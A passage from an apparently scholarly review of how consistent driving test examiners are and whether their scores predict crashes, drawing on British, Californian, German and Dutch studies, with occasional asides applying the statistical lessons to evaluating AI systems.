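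How often two tests agree also depends heavily on who takes them. If half the candidates averaged 0.1 failing errors per test and half averaged four, two tests with perfect examiners would give the same verdict about 90% of the time. De Winter and Kovácsová point out that very poor drivers probably keep practising instead of booking a test, which leaves a pool of rather similar candidates. Statisticians call this restriction of range. When candidates are much alike, small chance events decide who does better. For the same reason, a benchmark that reliably distinguishes a weak AI model from a strong one may rank two similar models largely by luck.

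Real driving breaks some of the model's assumptions. One serious error can unsettle a candidate and lead to another, and a tired candidate's error rate may be higher for the whole drive. The model is most useful for showing how little a short observation can reveal about rare errors, whether a person or an AI system makes them. If an AI system gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100 on average, it has about a 61% chance of giving none in a 50-conversation evaluation.

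Lengthening the test to make results more consistent would, without other changes, also make it harder to pass. *Equality in the driving test* (Smith, Christmas and colleagues, 2025) describes a 70-minute extended British test, which some drivers must take after being disqualified for a serious offence. If errors rise in proportion to time, a driver with a 61% chance of passing the ordinary 40-minute test would have a 42% chance of completing the extended one without a failing error.

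To be more accurate, the test would have to be longer and allow more failing errors. Under the present rule, a driver who averages 0.5 failing errors in an ordinary test passes 61% of the time, and one who averages two passes 14% of the time. If the test were four times as long and allowed three failing errors, the better driver would pass 86% of the time and the weaker one 4%. However, few licensing agencies would pass a candidate who endangered people three times.

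Baughan and Sexton therefore see an advantage in counting less severe faults, which are more common and so give the examiner more evidence. Britain moved in this direction in May 1999, a few months after the retest, by limiting the number of driving faults a candidate could make and still pass. But the limit was so high that fewer than one candidate in 200 failed because of it, so it can hardly have made verdicts much more consistent.

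### California's commercial drivers

Truck and bus drivers in California took a test scored in points, which is less coarse than a pass-or-fail result. The state let employers test their own drivers, and federal rules required the state to check that the employers' tests matched its own. Officials planned to retest a sample of drivers whom employers had passed, but first they needed to know how often a driver would get the same result twice on the state's test. Masten's comparison of driving schools with the DMV lacked such a baseline.

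Clarke (1995), in *An Evaluation of California's Commercial Driver License Drive Test*, had 131 drivers at nine DMV offices take the test twice. About half drove the same route both times but with a different examiner, and their two scores had a correlation of .28, which Clarke calls interrater reliability. The others kept the same examiner but drove a different route, and their scores had a correlation of .51, which she calls interroute reliability. She judged both too low for a driving test.

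The name "interrater reliability" is misleading here, because Clarke's examiners scored separate drives. Insurance might have restricted putting two examiners in one vehicle, and some commercial vehicles had no suitable place for a second examiner. Any change in the driver or the traffic between drives lowered the correlation, as did any disagreement between the examiners. The .28 therefore cannot be compared directly with the .69 that Shumaker found for California's car test, where both examiners watched the same drive.

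Examiners may still have contributed to the inconsistency. Every driver in the study drove twice, and the correlation between the two scores was .51 when the examiner stayed the same, even though the route changed, compared with .28 when the examiner was different. This is weak evidence that the drivers weren't the only cause. With 65 drivers in one group and 66 in the other, the difference could be due to chance. An examiner who scored both drives might also have remembered the first and given the second a similar score. The correlations for single offices were hardly usable, ranging from −.34 to .67 among those with eight drivers in the different-examiner group.

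Clarke also had to exclude 43 of the 174 drivers from the correlations because they committed a disqualifying error in one of their two tests. Drivers disqualified on the first drive did not take the second, because Clarke's team considered it too dangerous. Excluding these drivers narrowed the range of drivers compared, but as in Shumaker's study, it also hid the worst inconsistencies, which in Clarke's study came from drivers who completed one test and were disqualified in the other.

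Earlier tests of commercial drivers, which Clarke reviews, show how much the choice of reliability measure matters.

| Test | Agreement between raters | Consistency when drivers repeated the test |
|---|---|---|
| Off-road maneuvers, 1984 | .93 | .40 across two routes |
| COMDAT tractor-trailer test, 1984 | .65 | .43 with a new route and examiner |
| ESSEX road test, 1989 | .90 to .96 | .87 to .90 |

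On the off-road test, raters agreed almost perfectly, but drivers' scores on two courses matched poorly, so training the raters further could have done little to make the scores more consistent. COMDAT also had an internal reliability of .96, meaning the parts of a single test gave closely matching results. A reader couldn't tell from that figure alone that the score might change considerably with another examiner on another route.

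The ESSEX test, designed as a model for the whole United States, shows that driving tests can produce consistent scores. Clarke recommended that California adopt something like it. But good design did not guarantee consistent scores for every group. In the off-road part of the same program, retest reliabilities were about .50 for drivers of buses and smaller trucks, compared with .76 to .87 for drivers of tractor-trailers.

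### Dividing up the variation

Given the right combination of repeated scores, a researcher can use generalizability theory to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the driver, from the examiner and from the drive. The researcher can then use those estimates to predict how reliable a different arrangement would be, such as two drives with one examiner each.

California's ordinary car test shows how the first step works, because two examiners scored each driver on both routes. California DMV (2020) reports three correlations: .69 between examiners on the same drive, .66 between routes with the same examiner, and .60 when both changed. The last figure is the net reliability, which reflects only what stays the same about a driver across examiners and routes. Subtracting it from each of the other two figures gives the extra part that each one includes.

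| Source of variation | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between drivers | Net reliability | .60 |
| How well a driver did on one particular drive | .69 − .60 | .09 |
| An examiner's consistent view of a particular driver | .66 − .60 | .06 |
| Remaining disagreement about a particular drive | 1 − .60 − .09 − .06 | .25 |

The table leaves out differences in examiners' severity because correlations don't measure them. Even without those differences, examiners account for .31 of the variation, while changes between drives account for only .09. Baughan and Sexton concluded the opposite about Britain.

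Differences in timing and scoring could explain why the two findings differ. Californian drivers took their two drives in a row, so their mood and the weather had little time to change, and Jones likewise found scores very stable after half an hour. The Californian correlations also exclude disqualified drivers, whereas most failures in Britain resulted from a single serious fault. A total of many small errors should vary less from drive to drive than a verdict that depends on one rare error.

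The share for a particular drive includes the effect of how well the route suits the driver. When Bjørnskau tested Norwegian candidates from different areas on one route in and around Moss, those from Oslo made relatively more errors on rural roads, and those from outside the cities made more errors in city traffic. A town route and a country route would rank these candidates differently even if examiners made no mistakes and each candidate drove equally well every day.

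The same method can estimate how much of the variation in the British retest came from changes between drives and how much from examiners, but it needs a figure that the British researchers did not publish, which is how well examiners agree about the same drive. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the retest kappa of .25 is roughly the share of variation that comes from stable differences between candidates. If British examiners agreed about the same drive as often as the Swedish raters, kappa for one drive would be about .85 at British pass rates. Changes between drives would then account for .60 of the variation (.85 − .25) and examiners for only .15. With Norway's kappa of .42, changes between drives would account for .17 and examiners for .58.

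These two possibilities call for different remedies. The second step of generalizability theory predicts the reliability of an average verdict by dividing the variance from each source of error by the number of times that source is sampled. Adding a second examiner in the same car halves the variance due to examiners but not the variance between drives, while adding a second test with a different examiner halves both.

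| Arrangement | Reliability if British examiners agree like Sweden's | Reliability if they agree like Norway's |
|---|---|---|
| One test | .25 | .25 |
| One test with two examiners | .27 | .35 |
| Two tests, each with a different examiner | .40 | .40 |

If Baughan and Sexton are right about the candidates, putting a second examiner in the car would be almost a waste of money. Developers face a similar choice when they evaluate an AI system. Having more physicians grade the same 50 answers reduces the effect of any one physician's quirks, but the result still depends on those 50 prompts and on the answers the system happened to give. If most of the variation comes from the prompts, developers would do better to spend the money on new prompts.

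### How many tests would be enough?

The Spearman-Brown formula, which gave the reliability of two examiners' average score, also applies to repeated tests, where r is the reliability of one test and k is the number of tests. COMDAT has a net reliability of .43, so averaging two tests would give a reliability of (2 × .43) ÷ (1 + .43), or about .60, and averaging four would give .75. Each extra test adds less, because lasting differences between drivers already account for more of the variation in the average scores.

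Rearranging the formula gives the number of tests needed to reach a target reliability R:

k = R × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − R)).

Reaching a reliability of .80, a common target for decisions about individuals, would take about five or six COMDAT tests per driver. It would take 12 of the British tests, because that test's retest reliability is only .25.

The formula assumes that each test is a fresh sample of everything that can vary between tests. Twelve drives on the same afternoon with the same examiner would violate this assumption, because the examiner's opinion of the candidate and the candidate's state that day would carry over from one drive to the next. Doubling the length of one test would also help less than adding a second test on another day, because the longer test would cover more junctions and traffic but the candidate's nerves and the examiner would be the same.

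No licensing agency is likely to test every learner 12 times. de Winter and Kovácsová suggest two other ways to get more information. Computerized tests can show every candidate the same traffic, so the result doesn't depend on what they happen to meet on the road, but people misjudge distances in simulators and tend to drive faster in them than in a real car. In-car monitoring could record someone's driving over months instead of half an hour, on good days and bad, and show how they drive without an examiner beside them.

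## How the scoring form affects agreement

Two examiners who watch the same drive may record different errors because one is looking at the candidate's eyes and the other at a cyclist ahead. Test designers have tried to prevent this by deciding in advance where examiners should look and what to check there.

### Two ways to score a drive

In California's ordinary road test, the examiner watched for errors throughout the drive and marked every one. Shumaker likens this method, which most American states used, to one that McGlade developed in 1963. The examiner could record any number of errors, and the form did not specify which errors to look for at which moments.

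The alternative is to plan the scoring together with the route, so that the examiner scores named maneuvers, such as the second left turn, only at places chosen beforehand. California tried this in the Driving Performance Evaluation (DPE), a proposed replacement for its ordinary test. *An Evaluation of a New Driver Licensing Road Test* (Hagge, 1994) reports how well it worked and includes revised scoring instructions.

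Just before a maneuver, the examiner circles its number on the score sheet. Each number has a column of zeros below it, one for each behavior to check. At a stop sign, for example, the driver should look for traffic, brake smoothly, come to a full stop and stop within six feet of the line. The examiner strikes out the zero for anything the driver does wrong. If traffic makes the maneuver impossible to score, the examiner crosses out the whole column so that a missing observation isn't mistaken for a faultless performance.

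This method should improve agreement because both examiners check the same behavior at the same moment. It also gives every driver roughly the same number of chances to make an error. But examiners using the DPE could still mark a disqualifying error anywhere on the route, as in the older method.

### From Michigan to California

According to Shumaker's review, planned scoring goes back to the Michigan Driver Performance Measure of 1975. Its designers chose in advance where examiners would observe drivers. They focused on how drivers searched for hazards and controlled their speed and direction, whereas earlier tests had emphasized vehicle handling. The test took up to an hour, which was too long for a licensing office. In 1977, Vanosdall and colleagues halved the time and cut the number of examiners to one. They gave the shorter test to one group of drivers and Michigan's standard test to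 another. When drivers repeated their test with a different examiner, their two scores correlated at .59 on the shorter test and .40 on the standard one.

Two later tests also used fixed observation points. Jones's test at the University of Southern California had a same-day retest reliability of .80, but it needed two examiners and half an hour. Examiners agreed well on Oklahoma's ten-minute ADOPT, but scores for driving practices correlated at only .48 between alternative routes, so fixed observation points did not make ten minutes of driving a representative sample.

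In 1979, the Canadian researcher Engel and his colleagues borrowed the Michigan test's focus on speed, search and direction but had examiners score the whole route instead of fixed places. Their examiners agreed less than ADOPT's, but the two tests differed in too many other ways to show that scoring at fixed places caused the difference. Engel's approach later became the basis for the ESSEX test for commercial drivers and California's DPE.

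### California's results

Hagge tested the DPE between December 1993 and February 1994 in the same six offices Shumaker had used for her study of the ordinary test, with the same examiners as far as possible. They tested 480 novices applying for their first licence. Two examiners rode in each car and scored separately, and they swapped seats after every test so that neither always had the better view. A driver could make up to 20 errors and still pass.

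The examiners' verdicts correlated at .84. Since they failed close to half of the applicants, this means they agreed on about 92% of drives, almost the same rate as in Sweden. But agreement varied widely between offices.

| Office | Failed | Disqualified | Average errors | Agreement on verdict | Agreement on error count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Mateo | 29% | 16% | 16.1 | .94 | .92 |
| San Jose | 58% | 19% | 23.5 | .66 | .71 |
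| Westminster | 41% | 35% | 12.8 | .95 | .94 |
| Fullerton | 45% | 40% | 12.4 | .89 | .68 |
| West Covina | 52% | 41% | 15.7 | .90 | .88 |
| Oxnard | 61% | 51% | 15.2 | .68 | .79 |
| All six | 48% | 35% | 15.8 | .84 | .81 |

The error counts cover only the 312 applicants who finished the test. Hagge compared their DPE results with Shumaker's results for the ordinary test, which also exclude disqualified drivers.

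| Measure | Ordinary test | DPE |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-examiner agreement | .69 | .81 |
| Interroute reliability | .66 | .83 |
| Net reliability | .60 | .78 |

Agreement on the score rose by between .14 and .26 in five of the six offices. In San Jose it fell slightly, from .73 on the ordinary test to .71 on the DPE. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but other things had changed besides the form.

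### How much of the improvement came from the form?

The interroute and net figures are not directly comparable. For the ordinary test, Shumaker had applicants drive two routes in a row. For the DPE, Hagge had applicants drive once and divided the maneuvers into two sets, roughly the odd-numbered and the even-numbered. Both sets came from the same half hour, with the same weather and much the same traffic. These shared conditions would have made the DPE look more consistent than the ordinary test even if the form had made no difference.

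Each set was also only half a test, so Hagge used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the whole. This raised the estimate of interroute reliability from .71 to .83 and that of net reliability from .64 to .78. The formula works for interroute reliability but overstates net reliability, because an examiner's opinion of the driver carries over from one half of the test to the other.

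Generalizability theory can correct for this. Examiners' scores for the same half correlated at .76, so subtracting the other two correlations in the same way as for the ordinary test gives four shares for half a drive:

- lasting differences between drivers: .64
- how well a driver did on that half: .76 − .64 = .12
- an examiner's consistent view of a driver: .71 − .64 = .07
- remaining disagreement: 1 − .64 − .12 − .07 = .17

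Combining the two halves reduces the second and fourth shares to .06 and .085. The other two stay the same, so the new total is .855. Dividing each share by .855 gives the shares for a full drive.

| Source of variation | Ordinary test | DPE |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between drivers | .60 | .75 |
| How well a driver did on one drive or set of maneuvers | .09 | .07 |
| An examiner's consistent view of a particular driver | .06 | .08 |
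| Remaining disagreement | .25 | .10 |

This calculation predicts an inter-examiner agreement of .82 for the full DPE, very close to the .81 that Hagge measured. The Spearman-Brown formula would have predicted .86. Net reliability is .75, not .78, and even .75 is likely too high because both halves came from the same drive.

The large decrease is in remaining disagreement, from .25 to .10, as one would expect if the new form made examiners look at the same things at the same time. An examiner's consistent view of a driver did not become less important, and there is no obvious reason why a list of places to look would change that.

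A longer test would also have reduced the remaining disagreement. The ordinary test typically took 10 to 15 minutes, and the DPE took 5 to 10 minutes more. The same calculation suggests that lengthening the ordinary test from 12.5 to 20 minutes, without changing the form, would have raised its inter-examiner agreement from .69 to about .75, which is half of the improvement. Hagge also rescored his data for a shorter DPE that left out some maneuvers, and agreement was .77, still higher than on the ordinary test.

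Training could explain part of the rest. Before the DPE study, examiners had a week of training and three days of practice with two examiners in the car, compared with a one-day refresher before Shumaker's study. Many of the DPE examiners had also taken part in her study. To separate the effect of the form from that of the training, California would have had to train two groups of examiners equally well and give each group a different form. The DPE results are good evidence that planned scoring, more driving and more training together improve agreement, but they don't show how much planned scoring would improve it alone.

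### When the back-seat examiner could see the verdict

The agreement on verdicts, .84, has a weakness that the agreement on error counts does not. When the front-seat examiner disqualified an applicant, the test ended, so the back-seat examiner knew the verdict before completing the score sheet.

This happened in 168 of the 480 tests. A correlation of .84 implies that the examiners reached different verdicts in about 39 tests. If back-seat examiners always agreed with a disqualification, all 39 disagreements came from the 312 completed tests. Chance-corrected agreement on those tests would then be about .6, barely above the .55 that Shumaker found for completed ordinary tests.

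That is the worst case, since many disqualifying errors were probably obvious to both examiners. But the results from Fullerton suggest the problem is real. Examiners there agreed less about error counts (.68) than those in any other office, yet their agreement on verdicts was .89, and 43 of the 48 failures were disqualifications. The back-seat examiner could not learn which error had ended a test just by seeing it end, and agreement about the reason was lower, at .65 for dangerous maneuvers and .68 for driving at a disqualifying speed.

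In San Jose, disagreement about disqualification went in the other direction. Hagge's percentages imply that examiners recorded 12 disqualifications from the front seat, where they had to tell the applicant, and 18 from the back, where they did not. In at least six tests, then, the front-seat examiner let the applicant continue after a mistake that the back-seat examiner considered serious enough to end the test.

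### Disqualifying errors

Across the six offices, disqualifications caused 73% of the failures on the DPE. The other 27%, or 61 of the 480 tests, came from the planned scoring that made error counts more consistent. Most applicants who failed therefore did so on the part of the form that still worked the old way, with an examiner judging anything that happened at any point in the test.

The scoring criteria left examiners considerable discretion over these errors. Twelve percent of applicants made the most common one, an action that required the examiner to intervene. Examiners differ in how long they wait to intervene, and a nervous one may brake when a calmer one would let the driver correct the mistake. Dangerous maneuvers, the next most common error, included any action that "could have" forced another road user to take evasive action. The speed rule disqualified anyone who drove ten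 miles per hour above or below the limit, but also anyone who drove too fast or too slowly for safety.

The disqualification rate ranged from 16% in San Mateo to 51% in Oxnard. Hagge suggested that the differences might reflect applicants' ability, examiners' willingness to disqualify them or examiners' understanding of the criteria. A comparison with the ordinary test suggests that ability was not the whole explanation. Oxnard's front-seat examiners failed about six applicants in ten on both tests, but disqualifications rose from 37% of failing score sheets in Shumaker's study to 83% of failures on the DPE. The office's applicants are unlikely to have changed that much within about a year. Freeway driving gave them new opportunities for serious errors, but San Jose's applicants also drove on the freeway, and disqualifications there rose only from 27% to 33% of failures.

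San Jose's examiners recorded an average of 23.5 errors per completed test, far more than examiners in any other office. Some of these may have been mistakes that Oxnard's examiners would have treated as disqualifying rather than as ordinary errors. Even when the places to score are planned in advance, examiners can still disagree about how serious an error is.

### Scores near the pass mark

Hagge found that the number of applicants at each score dropped suddenly just beyond the limit of 20. If examiners simply counted errors, that number should change fairly smoothly from one score to the next.

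| Errors | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 11 | 13 | 21 | 18 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

If the 23 applicants with 20 or 21 errors had been equally likely to get either score, a split as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur only about once in a hundred times. Hagge thought examiners might have been passing applicants who belonged just below the standard. An examiner could easily decide at 21 errors that one of the marks had been too harsh, or could hesitate at 20 to record another.

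The ordinary test allowed examiners to be lenient openly. They could pass an applicant with 69 points, one short of the pass mark, but only 15 of the 969 passes in Shumaker's study were given this way. The DPE's instructions set a fixed limit with no such exception, so an examiner who wanted to pass a borderline applicant had to record fewer errors, and the score sheet would not show the leniency.

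The excess of applicants at 19 and 20 errors is perhaps a dozen people, and most of the 312 scores were too far from the limit for one or two marks to change the result. But the applicants near the limit are the ones for whom the test makes a difference.

### Agreement on individual errors

Examiners using the DPE agreed closely on behavior they could check at leisure from either seat. Agreement was .93 on whether the driver had parked correctly and used the parking brake at the kerb. It was between .91 and 1.00 on whether the wheels were straight while the driver waited to turn left, although very few applicants got this wrong.

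Agreement was much lower on whether drivers had looked for traffic. The most common error on the road part of the DPE was failing to check left and right when driving straight through an intersection. Applicants made this error at half of the intersections where examiners scored it, yet agreement was only .53 to .56. The examiners knew exactly when and where to look, but they had to infer what the driver had seen from small head and eye movements.

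Hagge also recruited 38 experienced drivers with clean records and at least five years of driving in California, most of them employees of the DMV and the rest of a motoring club. They failed to check at intersections almost as often as novices did, 1.6 times per test on average compared with 1.9. They stopped too far from the line, or over it, about twice as often. Hagge had expected some of this, because drivers pick up bad habits over the years.

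Overall, the experienced drivers did much better. Only 5% of them failed, and those who finished made an average of 10.6 errors, compared with 15.8 for novices. The examiners may have known who the volunteers were, especially the DMV's own staff, but Hagge thought this was unlikely to explain such a large difference. The total score evidently reflects driving skill or experience to some extent, but a few of its parts may mostly reflect how recently someone has had driving lessons, even if examiners score them consistently.

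### Unplanned events

An examiner who scores only at planned places ignores ordinary errors elsewhere. For example, if a driver passes a cyclist too closely between two scored intersections, the error does not count unless it is disqualifying. Suppose a driver makes one ordinary error every ten minutes on average. Under a Poisson model, the chance of making none in a 20-minute drive is about 14%. If the scored places cover only half of the drive, the chance that the examiner records none rises to about 37%.

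Examiners may also notice less between the places where they score. The DPE's instructions warned them that scoring properly would take all of their time, and they learned to observe specific maneuvers at specific points. This makes their records easier to compare, but it could distract them from an unplanned hazard. Rubrics for AI outputs have a similar gap when no criterion covers a mistake in the answer.

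Marking everything also has a disadvantage, because drivers face different unplanned events. One driver may meet a child chasing a ball while another drives down an empty street. Counting their responses gives the examiner important information about only the first driver and makes their totals harder to compare. The DPE's designers accepted the loss of information about minor errors but kept disqualifying errors as a safeguard, which still left much to the examiner's discretion.

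Planned scoring also means that a driver who knew the scoring places could drive carefully there and relax elsewhere. California kept its score sheets and the division of the maneuvers into sets confidential for security reasons. It also included straight stretches through residential and business areas, partly to put applicants at ease in the hope that they would drive as they normally did.

### Germany's electronic record

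Germany has tried to give its driving test a common structure while leaving examiners free to respond to events. *Optimisation of the practical driving test* (Sturzbecher, Mörl and Kaltenbaek, 2015) sets out the plan, which centres on a catalogue of driving tasks, such as dealing with intersections, and skills that matter in every task, such as observing traffic. The catalogue describes good and bad performance for each combination of task and skill. Examiners can adapt the test as it goes along, so candidates perform the standard tasks in different places.

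In the final version, examiners use a tablet to record slight errors, serious errors and instances of especially good driving. After the drive, they give an overall rating for each of eight driving tasks and five areas of competence. Candidates receive written feedback even if they pass.

Between September 2014 and February 2015, 43 examiners tried the system in about 9,000 real tests. Sturzbecher and colleagues measured agreement separately, in the small road studies. Examiners in those studies reached the same verdict every time, and their agreement on serious errors also met the minimum levels the researchers had set beforehand. Agreement on slight errors and overall ratings was satisfactory in the 35 car tests but not in 20 tests that mixed different licence classes. The researchers thought the examiners in the mixed tests had practised less and found it hard to switch between classes.

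They also filmed several practice tests and showed them to examiners at the start, in the middle and at the end of the trial. Five cameras recorded the view ahead, to both sides and behind, as well as the dashboard. Agreement was imperfect but rose with each session. The form stayed the same throughout, so practice was probably responsible. Familiarity with the films may have helped too, although the sessions were about eight weeks apart and the researchers changed the order of the films.

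Sturzbecher and colleagues argue that rising agreement is also a sign of validity, because individual errors should matter less as examiners gain experience. This is plausible for random errors but not for errors that examiners share. Germany introduced the reformed test in 2021.

### What Dutch examiners want from recorded data

Sensors can record things that the examiner misses and so never enters on a tablet. Driessen, Picco and colleagues (2021), in *Driving examiners' views on data-driven assessment of test candidates*, interviewed 37 Dutch examiners about using sensor data. Regional managers had suggested willing participants, so the group may have been more open to the idea than examiners in general.

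Asked about the strengths of the present test, the examiners most often mentioned being free to use their own judgment. Some remembered an older system of fault codes, under which a candidate automatically failed if the examiner had to intervene. They were glad that they could now weigh a mistake against the rest of the drive. The examiners also liked being able to change the route, for example to include more roundabouts if they suspected that a candidate struggled with them.

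Changing the route is an efficient way to investigate a suspicion because it produces more evidence where the examiner is unsure. But two examiners with different suspicions will then give the same candidate different tests. Several interviewees said that a gut feeling might influence the route but never the verdict. The route and the verdict are hard to separate, since a candidate who drives through six roundabouts has more chances to fail on one than a candidate who drives through two.

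Eight examiners complained that traffic conditions vary too much from test to test, a problem that scoring at fixed places would not solve. One of them, thinking about simulators, said, "I would like to have a car coming from the right, now".

The examiners most often suggested recording where candidates look (22 of 37) and how fast they drive (20). Eye-tracking could help with the traffic checks on which California's examiners agreed poorly. One Dutch examiner said that nobody can watch a candidate's eyes for the whole test. Others pointed out that eye movements are inconclusive, because some candidates look straight at an approaching car and pull out anyway, while others react to everything without visibly looking.

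Of the 37 examiners, 36 wanted data to help explain their verdict to the candidate, particularly one who disputed a fail. More than half did not want it to help them reach the verdict. Using recordings only to explain decisions would make those decisions easier to defend but no more consistent, since the examiner would already have decided. A few examiners told Driessen and colleagues that they would rather see the data before deciding. One suspected that examiners might remember negative moments better than positive ones, and expected to find some surprises when checking the record before announcing a result.

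## Do examiners' scores predict crashes?

Licensing agencies want consistent scores because they hope the scores separate safer drivers from more dangerous ones. Researchers can check this in two ways. The easier way is to test groups whose ability they already know, such as novices and experienced drivers, and see whether the better group scores higher. The harder way is to record drivers' scores and see who later crashes. A test that distinguishes known groups may still fail to predict crashes. Similarly, a swimming test will easily distinguish beginners from lifeguards, but it may not predict which of the beginners who pass will later get into trouble in the sea.

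### Novices and experienced drivers

When Hagge tried out California's planned test, the DPE, 48% of the novices failed, compared with 5% of the 38 experienced volunteers. The volunteers had to be under 50, drive at least 100 miles a week and feel comfortable on the freeway. Any useful driving test would separate such people from first-time applicants, so the DPE met only a minimum requirement.

The examiners could also have known which drivers were volunteers, since 22 of the volunteers worked in the DMV offices where they took the test. Even so, examiners disqualified two of the four volunteers in Oxnard. But the numbers in each office were very small, and in Westminster the volunteers averaged slightly more errors than the novices (14.2 against 12.8).

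*An Evaluation of the Validity of California's Driving Performance Evaluation Road Test* (Romanowicz and Hagge, 1995) repeated the comparison with 3,505 drivers at three offices. Most of the drivers were ordinary customers, which makes this much better evidence.

| Group | Drivers | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2,350 | 53% |
| Drivers with a licence from another state | 206 | 32% |
| Renewals with a good record | 343 | 15% |
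| Renewals who also had to take a written test | 449 | 24% |
| Drivers with three or more accidents in a year | 29 | 31% |
| Drivers with a limited-term licence, mostly for health reasons | 128 | 48% |

All six examiners failed novices more often than either of the two large renewal groups. However, they again knew which group each driver belonged to, because they had to write it on the score sheet. Office staff also seem to have sent the examiners only renewal drivers who were willing to take the test, who may have been more confident than the rest. On the other hand, staff told any driver who asked that the result would not decide whether they kept their licence. This gave renewal drivers less reason to try hard, which would have narrowed the gap.

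The study also showed how much examiners can differ in severity. In each office, one examiner's failure rate for novices was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than the other's, although both took the next person in line. Each examiner tested at least 249 novices. Shumaker's study of the ordinary test was too small to show such differences clearly.

Romanowicz and Hagge then compared drivers by their accident records. Among the 654 drivers with no accidents in the previous three years, 19.7% failed, compared with 26.2% of the 42 drivers with two or more. Adjusted for age, sex and examiner, the rates were 19.6% and 28.2%. If the two groups drove equally well, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six (p = .17), so the difference was not statistically significant.

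Accident-involved drivers failed more often, as expected, but the estimate of the difference is very imprecise. Eleven of the 42 failed, compared with about eight if they had failed at the accident-free group's rate, so the unadjusted difference amounts to about three people. The adjusted figures are compatible with anything from a fail rate 4 percentage points lower among accident-involved drivers to one 21 points higher. If the true difference was as large as the observed one, a study of this size had only about a one in four chance of finding it statistically significant. The observed difference was also about half as large as the difference in severity between two examiners in the same office.

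The accidents in this comparison came before the test, so it did not test prediction. Someone who has had two crashes may drive more carefully afterwards, and a bad driver who has been lucky so far counts as accident-free.

### American attempts at prediction

Early research found little relation between driving tests and accidents. McRae (1968), in *The Relation of Licensing Test Scores to Subsequent Driver Performance*, cites three US Army studies from the Second World War in which road tests and accidents correlated at .01, .03 and −.04. He also describes a 1958 comparison of 1,100 drivers involved in fatal accidents with 1,100 picked at random. Their licensing tests differed significantly on only 3 of 36 items: parallel parking and the signals for two left turns. About two items would have differed by chance alone. After results like these, one researcher suggested reducing the skills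 test to parallel parking.

McRae used the records of people aged 16 to 20 who got their licences in North Carolina in 1964 and 1965. He compared drivers who had a clean record for two years with drivers who had caused accidents. Since he did not know how far anyone drove, he added a group with one or two minor violations but no accidents. He reasoned that someone with a clean record might hardly drive, while someone with a speeding ticket must have driven at least a little.

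Total road-test scores differed significantly between the groups. When McRae analyzed 39 separate scores together, including those from tests of rules and signs, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .062). The road test therefore seemed to be only weakly related to later driving.

Only 616 of 70,889 young drivers had records bad enough for the accident group, which required two accidents with a violation, or one such accident and another major violation. Of these drivers, 588 were men. A young man was about 16 times as likely as a young woman to be in this group, a far larger difference than any that researchers have found between high and low scorers on a road test.

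### Driving faults and crashes in Britain

British studies have followed much larger groups. Maycock and Forsyth (1997) tracked people who took the test on one of four days in 1988 and 1989 through their first three years of driving. Drivers who made more errors of awareness and anticipation in the test tended to have more accidents later. For errors in set maneuvers, this was true only of women. Baughan and Sexton cite this study as the evidence behind the limit on driving faults that Britain introduced in 1999.

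California's examiners agreed closely about parking and wheel position but poorly about whether a driver had looked for traffic. This is a problem for test designers if awareness matters most for crashes, because examiners are then least consistent about the behavior most useful to measure.

Baughan and Sexton then examined whether people who pass with many driving faults later have more accidents. They sent questionnaires to drivers who had passed about seven months earlier, asking about accidents in their first six months and how much they drove. They matched 29,559 replies with the examiners' records.

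The number of faults had no relation to the number of accidents among men, and only a weak one among women. Women with more faults than a certain cutoff were significantly more likely to have had an accident than women with fewer, but this result is less convincing if Baughan and Sexton chose the cutoff after looking at the data.

But drivers with many faults also differed in other ways. They tended to be slightly older, drove fewer miles and were less likely to drive in the dark. To separate these influences, Baughan and Sexton fitted a statistical model:

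accidents = miles^b₁ × e^(b₂/age + b₃ × night driving + b₄ × driving faults)

The researchers estimate the four b values from the data. The first, b₁, describes how accidents rise with mileage. If b₁ is 1, doubling the mileage doubles the expected number of accidents, and if b₁ is 0.5, it multiplies that number by about 1.4. The last, b₄, describes the effect of driving faults among people of the same age who drive equally far and equally often at night. If b₄ is above zero, each extra fault raises the expected number of accidents by the same percentage. Baughan and Sexton found that drivers with more faults had more accidents after the model allowed for age, mileage and night driving, and that this effect was statistically significant.

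Differences in mileage can hide the relation between faults and accidents in the raw figures, as an invented example shows. Suppose b₁ is 0.5 and b₄ is 0.02. Anna passed with 2 faults and drives 4,000 miles in six months. Ben passed with 12 and drives 2,500 in the same period. Ben's ten extra faults multiply his expected accidents by e^0.2, or 1.22, but his lower mileage multiplies them by √(2,500 ÷ 4,000), or 0.79. The product is 0.97, so Ben can expect about as many accidents as Anna. If he drove as far as she does, he could expect 22% more than her.

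Baughan and Sexton describe two ways to interpret such a result. On the first view, drivers like Ben are less safe and should practise more before they get a licence. Passing them would mean relying on them to keep driving little, a habit that nobody fully understands and that could change at any time, for example when they start a job in another town. On the second view, there is no case for failing them, because they do not have more accidents.

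The second reading has further support. The model compares different people, so it can't show what would happen if one person drove more. Ben would face more danger on the extra miles but also gain experience. Baughan and Sexton could not be sure which effect would be stronger for an individual.

Mileage is also an imperfect measure of danger. According to the RAC Foundation's *Gender Differences in the Behaviour of Older Drivers* (2018), people who drive less than 2,000 to 3,000 miles a year have more collisions per mile than others. Dividing collisions by miles would therefore make almost any group that drove little look unsafe. The British model avoids this mistake because b₁ can be less than 1, but it has no term for the kinds of roads people use, and drivers with many faults may do more of their driving on busy town streets.

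An insurer would learn little from fault counts about which new drivers will have accidents. But the adjusted result gives examiners some reason to think the faults they record reflect something real about safe driving.

### Drivers who fail

The British study included only people who had passed, so none of them had committed a serious or dangerous fault in that test, or more than 15 driving faults. Baughan and Sexton could therefore study only the mildest faults, although serious faults cause nearly all failures. Learners who fail usually practise more and try again, so by the time they drive alone, their driving has changed since the test they failed.

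Leaving out the people who fail weakens any correlation between scores and crash risk. Suppose the correlation would be .30 if every candidate drove alone after the test. If only the top 40% pass, and scores follow a bell curve, the correlation among those who pass would be about .17. To measure the full correlation, an agency would have to license people who had just failed, which no agency is likely to do.

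Such data can be badly misleading, as an example from California shows. The state's DMV gives a special drive test to people whose fitness to drive is in doubt, often after a report from a doctor or the police. *Evaluation of California's Special Drive Test Program* (Hagge, 1995) compared accident records before and after the test.

| Accidents per 100 drivers | Passed (202 drivers) | Failed (93 drivers) |
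|---|---|---|
| Three years before the test | 35.6 | 33.3 |
| One year after the test | 10.4 | 1.1 |

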